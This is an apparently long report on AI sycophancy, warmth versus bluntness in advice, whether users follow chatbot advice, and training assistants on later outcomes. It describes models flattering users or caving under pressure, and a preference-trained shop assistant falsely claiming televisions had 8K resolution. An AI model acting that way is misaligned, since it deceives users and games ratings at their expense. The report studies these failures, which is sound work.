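Sycophancy can produce undue criticism. Naveed and Fain compared feedback on the same arguments, mathematical work and poems with and without a comment from the user. When the user said "I really dislike" the work, the baseline model's feedback became less positive in about 98% of the comparisons that showed a difference. The figure was 93% for the objective version. A user who called their own careful café plan terrible might get harsh feedback only because the assistant was agreeing with them.

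### False certainty and commands

Rewarding an assistant for explicit statements can discourage every hedge, including accurate ones. For example, it might learn to write "This café will fail" whenever it thinks failure is more likely than not. If its estimates are well calibrated, about four in ten of the cafés it gives a 60% chance of failing will survive, and users who notice may take its next warning less seriously.

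Advisers can seem less expert when they sound too sure, but the evidence for this, such as Palmeira and Heath's research, comes mainly from human advice. The stubborn models behaved as if they were certain, but those tests recorded whether their answers changed, not how confidently they expressed them. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.3 Instant, it promised both fewer caveats and less "overly declarative phrasing", which suggests that the same assistant can hedge too much and assert too much.

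Training for directness could also teach a model to give commands, because "Don't invest" is short and explicit, and a careless grader could prefer it to a recommendation with reasons. In an experiment by Cox and colleagues, a commanding chatbot persuaded less than a polite one, but its commands came from instructions, not from training for directness. Developers might also conclude that directness is enough because doctors' plain vaccine announcements raised vaccination rates, but those doctors had also learned to listen when a parent objected.

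### Whether users leave an assistant that disagrees

An assistant cannot warn someone who has stopped using it. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people briefly discuss a personal problem with three versions of GPT-4o: one that agreed with them, one that was neutral and one that challenged their views. When asked which version they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the one that agreed, compared with the 33% expected by chance. These people tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

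People who prefer one assistant do not necessarily stop using the others. In a separate study of 1,364 people, the same researchers assigned some to one of the three versions for 12 conversations over three weeks. The topics included questionable decisions, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. About 84% of people in the AI groups completed every conversation, and dropout did not differ significantly between the versions. But participants were paid, received a bonus for finishing, and could not switch to a friendlier version within the study. The result shows that people will put up with a challenging assistant under those conditions, but it does not show that they would choose one at home.

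Naveed and Fain also found no sign that people cut conversations short. Participants averaged 3.57 exchanges per discussion with the objective version and 3.38 with the baseline, and the four versions did not differ significantly. In a second experiment, 198 people wrote emails and revised them with the assistant's feedback. The final emails were about equally good with all four versions, so people who liked the objective version less did not get measurably better or worse results from it.

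Some users may learn to use a critical assistant for criticism. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) reports that, over three weeks, people with a challenging AI increasingly asked it to evaluate things. If that pattern holds, the café user might return to such an assistant for a verdict on their next plan. This is only a possibility, because the broader trend in how people turned to the AI for personal questions did not differ significantly between the challenging version and the others.

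Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025, when the company was preparing the GPT-4o update it later withdrew. A company that selects models by return rates has a reason to avoid disappointing users, even if no rater objects to a warning.

### The dispute over GPT-5's tone

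The best-known backlash against a less warm assistant began on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed the menu of older models. GPT-5 bantered and flattered less than the earlier model. The Star's *ChatGPT-5 hasn’t fully fixed its most concerning problem* (2025) quotes a user who missed the earlier model's "warmth and understanding that felt human", and others who felt they were losing a friend overnight.

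OpenAI retreated within days. Its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record that GPT-4o returned to the menu for paying users on 12 August. Three days later, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer because users had found it "too reserved and professional". It added small acknowledgements such as "Good question" and said its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* reports that this change also drew a backlash.

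In November 2025, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) introduced an even warmer default model, along with optional styles that included "Candid", described as direct and encouraging. Users had earlier complained that the assistant seemed distant, but by March 2026 they were objecting to comfort they hadn't asked for. OpenAI conceded that GPT-5.2 Instant could seem overbearing and make unwarranted assumptions about people's emotions, with phrases like "Stop. Take a breath." Data Phoenix relays reports that some users had cancelled their subscriptions over it.

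It is hard to tell how many people left ChatGPT because of its tone. Gizmodo, citing the New York Times, reports that OpenAI executives declared a "code orange" in October 2025 because the safer chatbot was not connecting with users and competition was growing. Platformer reports that Google's Gemini grew from 450 million to 650 million monthly users between July and October while ChatGPT's use levelled off, but people may have moved for Gemini's abilities, price or convenience. When OpenAI decided to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it each day, according to Fortune (2026). That could be about 100,000 people, and the figure understates the model's appeal because GPT-4o had returned only for paying users.

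Losing a familiar model is also different from getting unwelcome advice. Some of the people who complained in August had lost a working routine, and others had lost what they considered a companion. Their complaints are direct evidence that users can object to a sudden change of tone, but weak evidence that they object to honest advice.

*When AI Gives Advice* tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-5 differed in the quality of their advice. The researchers included GPT-4o partly because users had asked for it back. They had 161 people who gave advice at work, such as teachers and counsellors, judge replies without knowing the source. The replies answered posts from people who wanted help with self-discipline, a goal they already held. The raters scored GPT-4o slightly higher on almost every quality, though GPT-5 seemed slightly less sycophantic. The two models did about equally well when the raters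 ranked the replies overall, and GPT-4o's lead on long-term benefit was not statistically significant. The raters' small preference for GPT-4o therefore doesn't show that its advice would have helped people more.

### How much agreement is right

In July 2026, Science published an exchange about a study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that AI models side with users far more often than people do. In the letter *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepted that optimising for user satisfaction can bias models towards agreement, but questioned the human comparison because friends and colleagues also flatter each other, so online commenters may be an unusually strict standard. Meng also warned that reducing sycophancy could diminish the "perceived empathy and usability that drive adoption" (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*).

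Cheng and colleagues agreed in their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, that the right amount of agreement depends on the AI's role. People expect different things from an editor, an adviser and a neutral outsider, and often use one assistant in all three roles. The researchers had compared AI with outsiders because many users see it as neutral, and they got similar results with a second group of human judges recruited online. They said it was an open question whether friends would agree more or less.

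Much of the disagreement over the café warning is about roles in this sense. The user asked for an editor, and an editor who attacks the business idea may seem to overstep. But Cheng and colleagues also reported that people who saw the AI as more objective were more affected by its agreement. If the user takes a polished plan as approval from an independent adviser, the assistant's silence about the savings could do more harm than a friend's would.

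Developers' written rules try to combine honesty with tact. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". Claude may choose what to emphasise and frame it with compassion, but deliberately vague answers that placate people count as a breach of honesty. The constitution also lists lecturing or moralising when nobody asked as a fault. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models to act as a firm sounding board, not a sponge that hands out praise. By default, they should not withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding, and should express uncertainty when it matters.

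Under both documents, the assistant should mention the danger to the café user's savings, and neither document recommends bluntness for its own sake. The difficulty arises in training, when a grader has to judge whether a gentle sentence is compassionate or evasive, which a rule does not settle.

### A calculation with invented numbers

The chain from message to benefit shows how a blunt style could work better than a tactful one in a single conversation but worse in the long run. Suppose one assistant is blunt, and another is tactful but vague enough that some users miss the warning. The percentages below are invented.

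| Share of users who pass each link | Blunt | Tactful but vague |
|---|---|---|
| Keep reading | 90% | 90% |
| Understand the warning | 95% | 75% |
| Accept it | 60% | 60% |
| Intend to act | 60% | 60% |
| Act | 50% | 50% |
| Are better off as a result | 80% | 80% |
| **All six links** | **12.3%** | **9.7%** |
| Return with their next decision | 60% | 85% |

Out of 1,000 users, the blunt assistant helps 123 with the first decision and the vague one helps 97. Suppose each user faces three decisions that call for a warning, and anyone who leaves gets no warning elsewhere. The blunt assistant then produces 123 + (123 × 0.6) + (123 × 0.6²), or about 241 good outcomes, compared with about 250 for the vague one.

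| Decisions faced | Good outcomes, blunt | Good outcomes, tactful but vague |
|---|---|---|
| One | 123 | 97 |
| Two | 197 | 180 |
| Three | 241 | 250 |

Small changes in these assumptions reverse the result after three decisions. If 65% of the blunt assistant's users return instead of 60%, its total rises to 255 and it comes out ahead. It also comes out ahead if only 70% of users understand the vague warning, which lowers the other assistant's total to 233. But if bluntness provokes enough resistance that only 50% accept the warning, the blunt assistant falls behind by the second decision.

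The comparison also depends on the stakes of each decision. If protecting the retirement savings is worth ten times as much as either later decision, the blunt assistant scores about 1,350 points under the original figures and the vague one about 1,125. A developer who counted only returning users would miss this, because some of the users who followed the advice about their savings would not have come back.

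The blunt assistant's advantage comes entirely from being understood. An assistant that was equally clear but still kept 85% of its users would produce about 317 good outcomes over three decisions. Research on politeness gives some reason to think such an assistant is possible.

### Tact needs a check on content

Training an assistant to be tactful rather than blunt can bring flattery back if the training doesn't also check what the assistant recommends. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the update the company withdrew in 2025 included adjustments meant to make the model's personality more intuitive. In the warmth experiments described earlier, models that learned to sound kinder also agreed with more false beliefs. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) cites that side effect as one reason to correct the model's behaviour directly. It also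 cites evidence that labels warning users about sycophancy change how they see the assistant but don't reliably reduce its influence on them.

Naveed and Fain instructed their mildly sycophantic version to acknowledge the user's perspective before raising concerns and to disagree very gently, though it could still point out mistakes. Under repeated pressure, its accuracy fell to 44.7%, compared with 59.6% for the baseline, and users did not rate it significantly higher than the baseline. Gentle wording alone may not have caused the drop, because they also instructed this version to look for reasons why the user might be right.

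OpenAI's claim that it made GPT-5 warmer without increasing sycophancy suggests that developers can separate the two, if its internal tests were sensitive enough. For the café, a developer could check three versions of the same request:

- When the plan risks most of the user's savings, the reply should state the danger and recommend a smaller investment, however kindly it does so.
- When the plan risks only £500 that the user can spare, the reply should not invent a serious objection.
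- When the user answers the warning with details of a generous pension, the assistant should revise its advice. If the user only insists that the friend is an excellent cook, it should not.

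## Whether people do what an AI advises, and whether it helps them

An assistant could reply well to all three versions of the café plan and still leave the user's savings at risk, because someone who accepts the warning and means to invest less may not do so. Most studies of advice measure only ratings or intentions. Some researchers have asked people weeks later what they did, and one research team used a watch to measure it.

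### The gap between intending and doing

Prestwich (2015) describes a review of research on exercise, condom use and cancer screening. In the median study, 47% of the people who intended to act did not, while 7% of those who did not intend to act did so anyway. The mismatch between intentions and behaviour therefore comes mainly from people who intended to act but didn't. Psychologists call this the intention–behaviour gap, which Jekauc (2025) describes as significant and persistent.

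Intentions predict behaviour. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, report an average correlation of 0.53 across 422 studies. But the correlation exaggerates what an adviser can achieve by changing a person's mind, because someone who already runs every week will both intend to run and do it. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, considered 47 experiments that strengthened the intentions of a randomly chosen group to be better evidence. In these experiments, a medium-to-large change in intentions changed behaviour by only 0.36 standard deviations.

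People fail to act for ordinary reasons, such as forgetting. In one experiment that Sheeran and Webb describe, 8% of healthy young adults forgot to do something they had intended after a delay of five seconds, and 24% forgot when their attention was divided. People also miss brief opportunities, put off unpleasant tasks or have second thoughts when the moment comes. Worry can stop them too. People who were anxious about a coming psychotherapy appointment were more likely to miss it, even when they strongly intended to go. The café user may similarly dread telling their friend.

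Intentions based on a person's own beliefs about what will happen predict behaviour better than intentions based on social pressure. If this holds for advice from an AI, a user who gives in to "You must not do this" may be less likely to follow through than one who has seen for themselves what they could lose. The best sign that someone will act on an intention is that it stays the same over time. Stable intentions also hold up better when someone argues against them, as the friend probably will.

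Unwelcome advice may have one advantage here, because it often recommends not doing something. A user who decides against investing in the café can follow the advice by leaving the money where it is. People seldom do things they don't intend to do, but the 7% figure for this comes from behaviour such as exercise, which is easy to avoid. Not investing may be harder, because the friend is waiting for the money, and a user who wants to invest a smaller sum has to say so.

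### If-then plans

An if-then plan names a situation and what the person will do in it: "If X happens, then I will do Y." Psychologists call this an implementation intention, though advice researchers use that term for any intention to follow advice. Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) explain that the plan ties the action to a cue that prompts the person to act, so they don't have to decide when.

In *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006), Gollwitzer and Sheeran combined 94 tests involving more than 8,000 participants. If-then plans improved goal achievement by 0.65 standard deviations compared with having the goal alone. In the median health study, 53% of people who intend to act do so, and a standard conversion suggests that an effect of this size would raise that to about 79%. This estimate may be too high for the café user, who has to disappoint a friend.

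An assistant could help the user write plans for the points where their intention is most likely to fail:

| What could go wrong | If-then plan |
|---|---|
| The user keeps putting off the conversation | "If I've finished breakfast on Saturday, then I'll phone my friend about the smaller amount." |
| The friend asks for the full sum | "If my friend asks for more, then I'll say that I've set a limit." |
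| The user wavers when making the payment | "If I open my banking app to send the money, then I'll check the amount against the figure I wrote down." |

These plans are useful only once the user has decided to invest less. Offering them with the first warning would assume that the user already agrees, so the assistant should wait for the user's answer.

### How judgements of advice hold up over time

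Guntzviller, Pulido and colleagues (2023), in *An extension of advice response theory over time*, followed 122 college students who received advice from someone close to them, usually a friend. The students completed surveys before the conversation, right after it and about 12 days later, and wrote essays after four weeks.

Students who were more satisfied with the relationship beforehand rated the advice as more likely to work. Those ratings predicted whether students later intended to follow the advice, and also whether they said they had followed it. This does not show that the ratings caused students to follow the advice.

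The students mostly viewed the advice favourably, and their views mostly stayed the same. Early ratings would be a reasonable guide to later ones if this were true of advice in general, but the study provides little evidence about whether a person who resents a warning comes to value it, because views that were favourable at the start had little room to improve. The essays also suggested that some students' responses depended on whether they remembered the advice at all. An assistant could help with this by giving the user a short written version to keep.

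### The AI Security Institute trial

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether people follow personal advice from a chatbot (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). It recruited 2,302 adults who broadly matched the UK population. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships as a topic, answered questions about it, such as whether they drank more than they would like, and then talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of them returned and reported whether they had followed its advice.

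The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine versions of the chatbot. In the control version, it discussed the participant's hobbies or interests. The other eight discussed a personal problem and combined three settings, each of which could be on or off:

- **Safety.** The chatbot received either a brief instruction to keep the user safe or a long list of rules, such as giving only evidence-based advice and referring people to experts.
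- **Actionable advice.** It was to act either like a good friend who could give any kind of advice, or like a skilled counsellor, therapist or physician who gave specific steps.
- **Personal information.** It either did or did not see the participant's demographic details and questionnaire answers.

| Group | Reported following the advice |
|---|---|
| Hobby chat | 59.5% |
| Personal problem, all eight versions | 75.6% |
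| Personal problem, without personal information | 73.6% |
| Personal problem, with personal information | 77.7% |

People who discussed a problem were 16 percentage points more likely to report following advice than those who discussed a hobby (interval 10 to 22 points). Giving the chatbot personal information added about four points (interval 0.2 to 8, barely excluding zero). Chatbots without it still knew which problem the person had chosen and how they had described it, so the trial tested the value of extra background.

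The safety rules and the instruction to give actionable advice made no reliable difference. This is only weak evidence against spelling out concrete steps, because the instruction raised the share of messages containing advice by just two percentage points or so, though it also made the average message about 42 words longer. The instruction also changed the chatbot's role from friend to professional, which could have offset any effect of asking for actionable advice.

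### Surprise, flattery and high stakes

Luettgau and colleagues also compared people who followed the advice with people who did not. They did not randomly assign any of the differences below, so these results are correlations and cannot show what made people act.

Participants' stated intention to follow the advice was the strongest predictor of whether they later reported following it. Each extra point on the intention scale nearly doubled the odds. After accounting for intention, ratings of how concrete, safe or valuable the advice was did not detectably predict whether people reported following it. These ratings could still matter, since people may form an intention partly because the advice seems valuable.

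People were also more likely to follow advice that surprised them, and the odds rose by about 14% with each point of surprise. This is mildly encouraging for assistants that warn users about dangers they have overlooked. But surprising advice can also be welcome. A tired person might be surprised and relieved to hear that drinking their coffee at a different time could help them sleep.

The researchers found no evidence that overall sycophancy predicted whether people followed the advice. When they later split sycophancy into five parts, people whose chatbots flattered them more or sought their approval more were more likely to report following the advice. Testing five parts makes a chance result more likely. GPT-4o also graded the sycophancy of conversations it had written itself, and keen participants may have drawn more praise from the chatbot and been more ready to act anyway. If flattery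 does make people follow advice, it presumably makes them follow bad advice too.

High stakes did not seem to make people more cautious. More than 60% reported following advice that the automatic grader had classed as high-stakes, as did 62% of those with the most severe problems. Luettgau and colleagues worry that people rely on an AI just as much when a mistake would do them more harm. The grader's examples of the highest stakes included divorce and large investments, so the café plan would belong in that class. But few of the conversations had stakes that high, and most participants raised fairly low-stakes problems.

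### Whether the advice helped

Two to three weeks after the conversation, people who had received personal advice reported no better well-being than people who had chatted about hobbies. The well-being score combined answers about mood, anxiety, sleep, physical symptoms, work and social life. The advice group scored slightly lower than the hobby group right after the conversation, perhaps because thinking about a problem is less pleasant than talking about a hobby, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up.

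People whose chatbot had personal information about them also scored slightly higher at the follow-up than people whose chatbot did not, but no higher than the hobby group. There was no sign of widespread harm. In every group, about 6 to 8% of people had noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety at the follow-up. But a filter replaced any reply it flagged as potentially harmful, so participants had more protection than ordinary users of the model.

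People who followed the advice reported greater improvements in well-being than those who did not. They also rated its effect on how they felt roughly one point higher on a five-point scale. Both differences were about as large when the advice was about a hobby, so they do not establish that following the advice helped. Motivated people may simply be more likely both to try things and to feel better.

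Advice conversations and hobby chats might both have helped compared with no conversation, but the trial had no group that tested this. Well-being is also a broad measure, so someone who solves one problem at work may be glad they did without scoring higher on questions about sleep and friendships.

Measuring well-being after three weeks could even make good but unwelcome advice look harmful. A café user who follows the warning might spend those weeks disappointed and on bad terms with the friend, while one who ignores it enjoys planning the opening. The financial benefit of keeping the savings would appear years later. A trial of such advice would need to measure the outcome the advice was meant to improve.

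### What the 75.6% does not tell us

The 75.6% who said they followed the advice looks high, given that about half of the people who intend to do something healthy fail to do it. The way the trial measured following may partly explain this. People reported their own behaviour, and the researchers acknowledge that participants may have misremembered it or given the answer that sounded best. Each answer was also counted only as yes or no. A user who invested £90,000 in a café instead of £100,000 could sincerely say yes, though most of the risk would remain.

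Some participants would have taken the same steps without the chatbot. Comparing them with the hobby group does not correct for this, because the hobby group received different advice. The 16-point gap is therefore a difference between two kinds of conversation and does not measure the share of people the chatbot persuaded.

The more important limit is that little of the advice was likely to be unwelcome. Participants picked a problem from their own lives, and the chatbot's task was to help them work through it. Those who chose to talk about smoking, for example, had answered a question about whether they would like to give up. Advice on how to quit serves a goal they may already have. The café user, by contrast, wants to go ahead. Under the long safety instructions, the chatbot also had to make decisions collaboratively and never force them on the user. The researchers did not record whether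 the advice went against what people had planned, so the trial does not show how often people follow an AI that opposes them.

### Personalisation

In another trial, people were at first less receptive to a personalised AI. In *Tailored to you*, the five-day study of relationship advice, researchers at Google DeepMind randomly assigned 992 people to one of three versions of a model. One version received a summary of a long questionnaire about the participant, another received summaries of earlier conversations, and the third received neither.

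After the first session, people who used either personalised version reported lower advice uptake than people who used the ordinary one, by 0.41 standard deviations for the questionnaire version and 0.35 for the memory version. Uptake then rose in all three groups, fastest with the questionnaire version, and by the fifth day the gap had narrowed considerably.

The researchers suggest that a model may feel intrusive and provoke reactance if it seems to know someone too soon. That explanation doesn't fit the memory version, which had no earlier conversations to draw on in the first session. At that point it differed from the ordinary version only in its instructions to personalise its replies, which the researchers note may explain the early gap. Participants also found the personalised versions no creepier than the ordinary one.

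This result does not directly contradict the AI Security Institute's, because DeepMind's participants answered right after each conversation, while the institute's had two to three weeks to act. Together, the trials suggest that personal information has a modest effect that depends on how the assistant uses it. In the café case, the assistant should ask about the user's pension mainly because it needs the answer to give the right advice.

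After five days in the DeepMind trial, people who had used the ordinary or memory version felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than they had before. Those who had used the questionnaire version did not show this drop for friends and experts. If the change lasted and affected behaviour, a café owner who relied on an assistant might be less likely to consult an accountant who could spot the assistant's mistakes.

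### Warmer chatbots and health

Developers often try to make health chatbots more effective by improving how they talk. In *Effectiveness of Communication Competence in AI Conversational Agents for Health* (2025), Qin, Nan and colleagues combined the results of 25 experiments, which had 4,525 participants in total. Each experiment compared a chatbot that had more social skills, such as empathy, small talk or humour, with one that had fewer.

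| Outcome | Advantage of the more skilled chatbot, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Ratings of the chatbot | 0.45 |
| Psychological outcomes, such as mood and stress | 0.49 |
| Use of the chatbot, or intention to use it | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Health outcomes | 0.18 (not significant) |

This resembles the pattern among friends, where politeness improved ratings and coping more than intentions. But the estimate for health outcomes comes from only three studies, and its confidence interval runs from −0.13 to 0.50. Leaving out one of those studies raises the estimate to 0.44, and leaving out another reduces it to zero, so we don't know whether a warmer manner improves health.

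The term "health outcomes" is too strong for what these studies measured, which was mainly whether people intended to do something healthy, such as cook a recommended recipe or get vaccinated, or how much they disclosed to a mental health professional. The experiments also date from 2023 or earlier, so many of the chatbots were much less capable than current assistants. Qin and colleagues call for research on actual changes in behaviour, adherence to treatment and symptoms.

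### An exercise coach and a watch

In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2026) measured behaviour directly. They gave 54 people an exercise app for four weeks and collected data from their Apple Watches. They randomly assigned 26 people to a version with language-model features, including a chatbot coach called Beebo, and 28 to a version without them. Both versions had weekly plans, reminders and a picture of a garden that grew as people exercised.

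| | With the language model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Met the recommended 150 minutes a week before the study | 31% | 41% |
| Met it during the study | 74% | 71% |
| Planned activity completed | 87% | 83% |
| Rise in satisfaction with own activity (five-point scale) | 1.4 | 1.0 |

Across both groups, people walked about 1,680 more steps a day than before. The increase was 692 steps smaller in the group with the language model, but the margin of error is roughly 850 steps. That group seemed to keep up its activity slightly better from week to week, although this difference was also too uncertain to rely on. The trial was too small to show whether the coach increased exercise, and the researchers had not designed it to.

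The app may not have caused all of the extra steps. Every participant used some version of it, so the trial had no comparison group without the app. The researchers paid people to take part and chose those who were at least considering more exercise. The trial also ran in May and June, after a three-month baseline that began closer to winter, so better weather may have contributed.

People who had the language model spent 5.6 times as long in the app, rated its advice more highly and became more convinced that their activity was good for their health. These measures alone might overstate the language model's importance, because participants in both groups credited the weekly plans, reminders and garden with keeping them going. One user of the Beebo version said, "if I don't schedule a date and time, it doesn't happen". This fits the evidence on if-then plans. Both groups made plans, which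 may explain why both improved.

Several participants liked Beebo's gentle manner, and one compared it favourably with a gym trainer who had always pushed her. Others wanted more resistance. One complained that Beebo accepted whatever he proposed, and that "no trainer worth their fee would do that". Another felt that it was talking him out of exercising by offering to reduce his plan. Jörke and colleagues did not test a coach that told people plainly when they were aiming too low. That would be easier to test than advice on retirement savings, because a watch can record within weeks whether people exercised more.

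## Training and testing assistants on what users later do

A developer who wants to reward useful advice has to choose between measures that are easy to collect and measures that come close to the user's benefit. A watch can record whether someone exercised, but no device can tell a developer whether a user protected their retirement. Ratings of perceived helpfulness are the easiest to collect, but they can miss large differences in what people do. In the weight-loss study, patients were about equally satisfied with three ways of making an offer, although attendance differed by 45 percentage points. There are at least four alternatives to ratings, and the closer they come to measuring behaviour, the harder they are to use.

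### Separate scores for content and tone

The simplest change is to replace raters' single overall score with separate ratings from two groups. One group judges whether the reply identifies the danger, gets the facts right and recommends something sensible, and the other judges whether it is respectful to the user. The first group could read the reply as a plain list of claims and recommendations, so that its charm or bluntness can't sway them.

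If the developer adds the content and tone scores together, a pleasant but wrong reply can beat a correct one. Suppose a reply that praises the café plan gets 3 out of 10 for content and 9 for tone, while a curt warning gets 8 and 3. The praise wins by 12 to 11. The developer can instead reject any reply that scores below 7 for content and use tone only to choose among the rest. This rules out the praise but still rewards the assistant for giving the warning kindly.

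The content raters need expertise and time to check facts, because ordinary readers are poor at noticing false claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of only 0.05 between how much of what a persuader said was inaccurate and listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Even expert raters would be judging the reply without knowing what any user did with it.

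### Ratings after the consequences

Someone who rates advice straight away has to guess how things will turn out, and the advice itself can distort the guess. An assistant that exaggerates the café's prospects makes the user more hopeful, and a hopeful user gives a higher rating. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to remove this incentive by showing raters the consequences first. Their main experiment used an AI shop assistant and simulated customers:

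1. A customer with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, asks the assistant about three products. The assistant can see the full specifications and the customer can't.
2. The customer decides whether to buy one.
3. The simulation reveals whether the purchase meets the requirement.
4. The customer compares two such experiences, and training favours the assistant's behaviour in the better one.

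A larger language model simulated the customers and supplied the outcomes, and the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training. They trained a second version on ratings that customers gave before learning the outcome, as in ordinary preference training. That version became more popular but less useful as training went on. In one example, a customer was choosing among three televisions, none of which had 8K resolution. The second version told the customer that two of them did, while the version trained with hindsight said that none did.

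The researchers then had 200 real people shop with one version or the other. Participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. The benefit score was −1 for an unsuitable purchase and 0 for buying nothing. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, and scored higher the closer its price was to the cheapest suitable product's.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings with hindsight |
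|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (buyers returning the product) | 64% | 23% |

On immediate ratings alone, a developer would have slightly preferred the assistant that left customers worse off than if they had bought nothing.

The shop was an easy case, because the researchers gave each participant a single requirement and could reveal at once whether the product met it. A café takes years to succeed or fail, so a developer would have to simulate its future. Liang and colleagues point out that the assistant can't gain by distorting a simulation that has no access to the conversation. But an inaccurate simulation, such as one in which nearly every café thrives, would still train the assistant to give bad advice.

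The rating scale creates another problem when luck is involved. Suppose that 60% of cafés like this one succeed. A user whom the assistant encouraged might rate it 5 if the café thrives and 1 if it fails, an average of 3.4. A user whom it persuaded to invest less might rate it 2 if the café thrives, because they missed the profits, and 5 if it fails, an average of 3.2. These invented numbers show how hindsight ratings could favour encouragement despite a 40% chance of losing most of the user's savings. A five-point scale is too narrow to reflect how much worse it is to be poor in old age than to miss a profit. A developer could instead score the simulated outcomes by the user's income in retirement, or show raters the whole range of outcomes at once.

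### Asking users weeks later

An assistant could also ask real users what happened. This can work when researchers pay people to answer. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, about 95% of paid participants returned after two to three weeks. Ordinary users have less reason to reply, and those with good news may reply more often, which would lead the developer to overestimate how well the advice worked.

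Asking "How much did you put in?" would reveal more than asking whether the user followed the advice. The assistant should also ask more than once, because the effects of a conversation can fade. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues surveyed people again 5 to 10 months after a conversation about politics, the AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. A café user who agrees to invest less but hasn't yet told the friend may similarly return to the original plan.

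Some of what users do is recorded, so nobody has to ask them about it. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) suggests that models could learn from what people do inside a system, such as buying, returning, editing or cancelling. A customer may thank an assistant for useless help, but "actions carry no courtesy", and a returned product can reveal a mistake that nobody noticed at the time. The paper calls this an open next step and notes that behaviour is also a biased signal. For the café, the relevant record is in the user's bank account, which an assistant should not inspect without permission.

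### Comparing wordings on observed behaviour

Records of behaviour can't show whether the wording of advice made a difference, because people who receive different wordings usually differ in other ways too. To test this, a developer has to assign wordings at random while keeping the facts and the recommendation the same. When a warning concerns someone's savings, every group should receive it, so the test has to compare different wordings of the warning.

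Such comparisons need many people. In the Luettgau trial, giving the chatbot personal information raised the share of people who reported following its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Suppose two wordings differed by as much. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the standard approximation is:

people per group ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

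Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 7.85 reflects the chosen threshold and chance of detection. The calculation is 7.85 × (0.194 + 0.173) ÷ 0.041², or about 1,700 people per group. The number depends heavily on the size of the difference:

| Rates compared | Difference | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 73.6% and 83.6% | 10 points | About 260 |
| 73.6% and 77.7% | 4.1 points | About 1,700 |
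| 73.6% and 75.6% | 2 points | About 7,400 |

The trial had at most about 1,000 people on each side of this comparison, if its nine groups were equal in size. That gave it only slightly better than an even chance of detecting a difference this small, which helps explain why its estimate was barely distinguishable from zero.

A company with hundreds of millions of users could find 3,400 people in a day, but it would need their consent, and far fewer of them would be about to risk their retirement savings. Small academic studies will mostly detect large effects.

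Experiments with real money are possible. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they chatted by text with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional fundraisers, or with an AI about something unrelated. The fundraisers earned £140 an hour and came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the unrelated chat, the fundraisers increased donations by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence. The researchers had told Claude to explain what individual donations achieve, an efficacy argument of the kind that helps human advisers.

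About four and a half months later, when participants received a new £1 bonus, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between those who had talked to the AI and those who had talked to a fundraiser. Rewarding an assistant for what users do within the hour might therefore reward effects that don't last.

### When more uptake does harm

All these measures count it as progress when more people follow advice, but that is true only if the advice is good enough. Suppose that following right advice brings a benefit B, following wrong advice does harm H, and the advice is right with probability p. Each additional person who follows it gains, on average:

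p × B − (1 − p) × H

This is positive only when p is greater than H ÷ (B + H). The values below are invented. "Right" means the action was the better bet for this user, whatever happened afterwards.

| Advice | Benefit if right | Harm if wrong | Must be right more often than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the café's accounts to an accountant | 5 | 0.1 | 2% |
| Put much less into the café | 10 | 2 | 17% |
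| End a relationship after hearing one side | 2 | 8 | 80% |

An assistant can reasonably press someone to see an accountant even if the visit will probably be unnecessary, but it needs much better evidence before encouraging someone to leave a partner. In the café example, much of the uncertainty is about facts the user knows and the assistant doesn't, such as the size of their pension, so asking about them can raise p with less effort than any change of wording.

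The formula assumes that a new wording increases the uptake of right and wrong advice equally. Suppose 70 users get right advice and 30 get wrong advice, and following right advice helps a user as much as following wrong advice harms one. A wording that raises the uptake of both kinds of advice by 10 percentage points helps seven more people and harms three more. A second wording that raises the uptake of right advice by 10 points and of wrong advice by 30 helps seven more and harms nine more. A developer who measured only total uptake would prefer the second wording.

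That danger is realistic, because accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion in the political conversations. An evaluation should therefore include some cases where the assistant's advice is wrong, and check that users are less likely to follow it.

### What a reward for influence teaches

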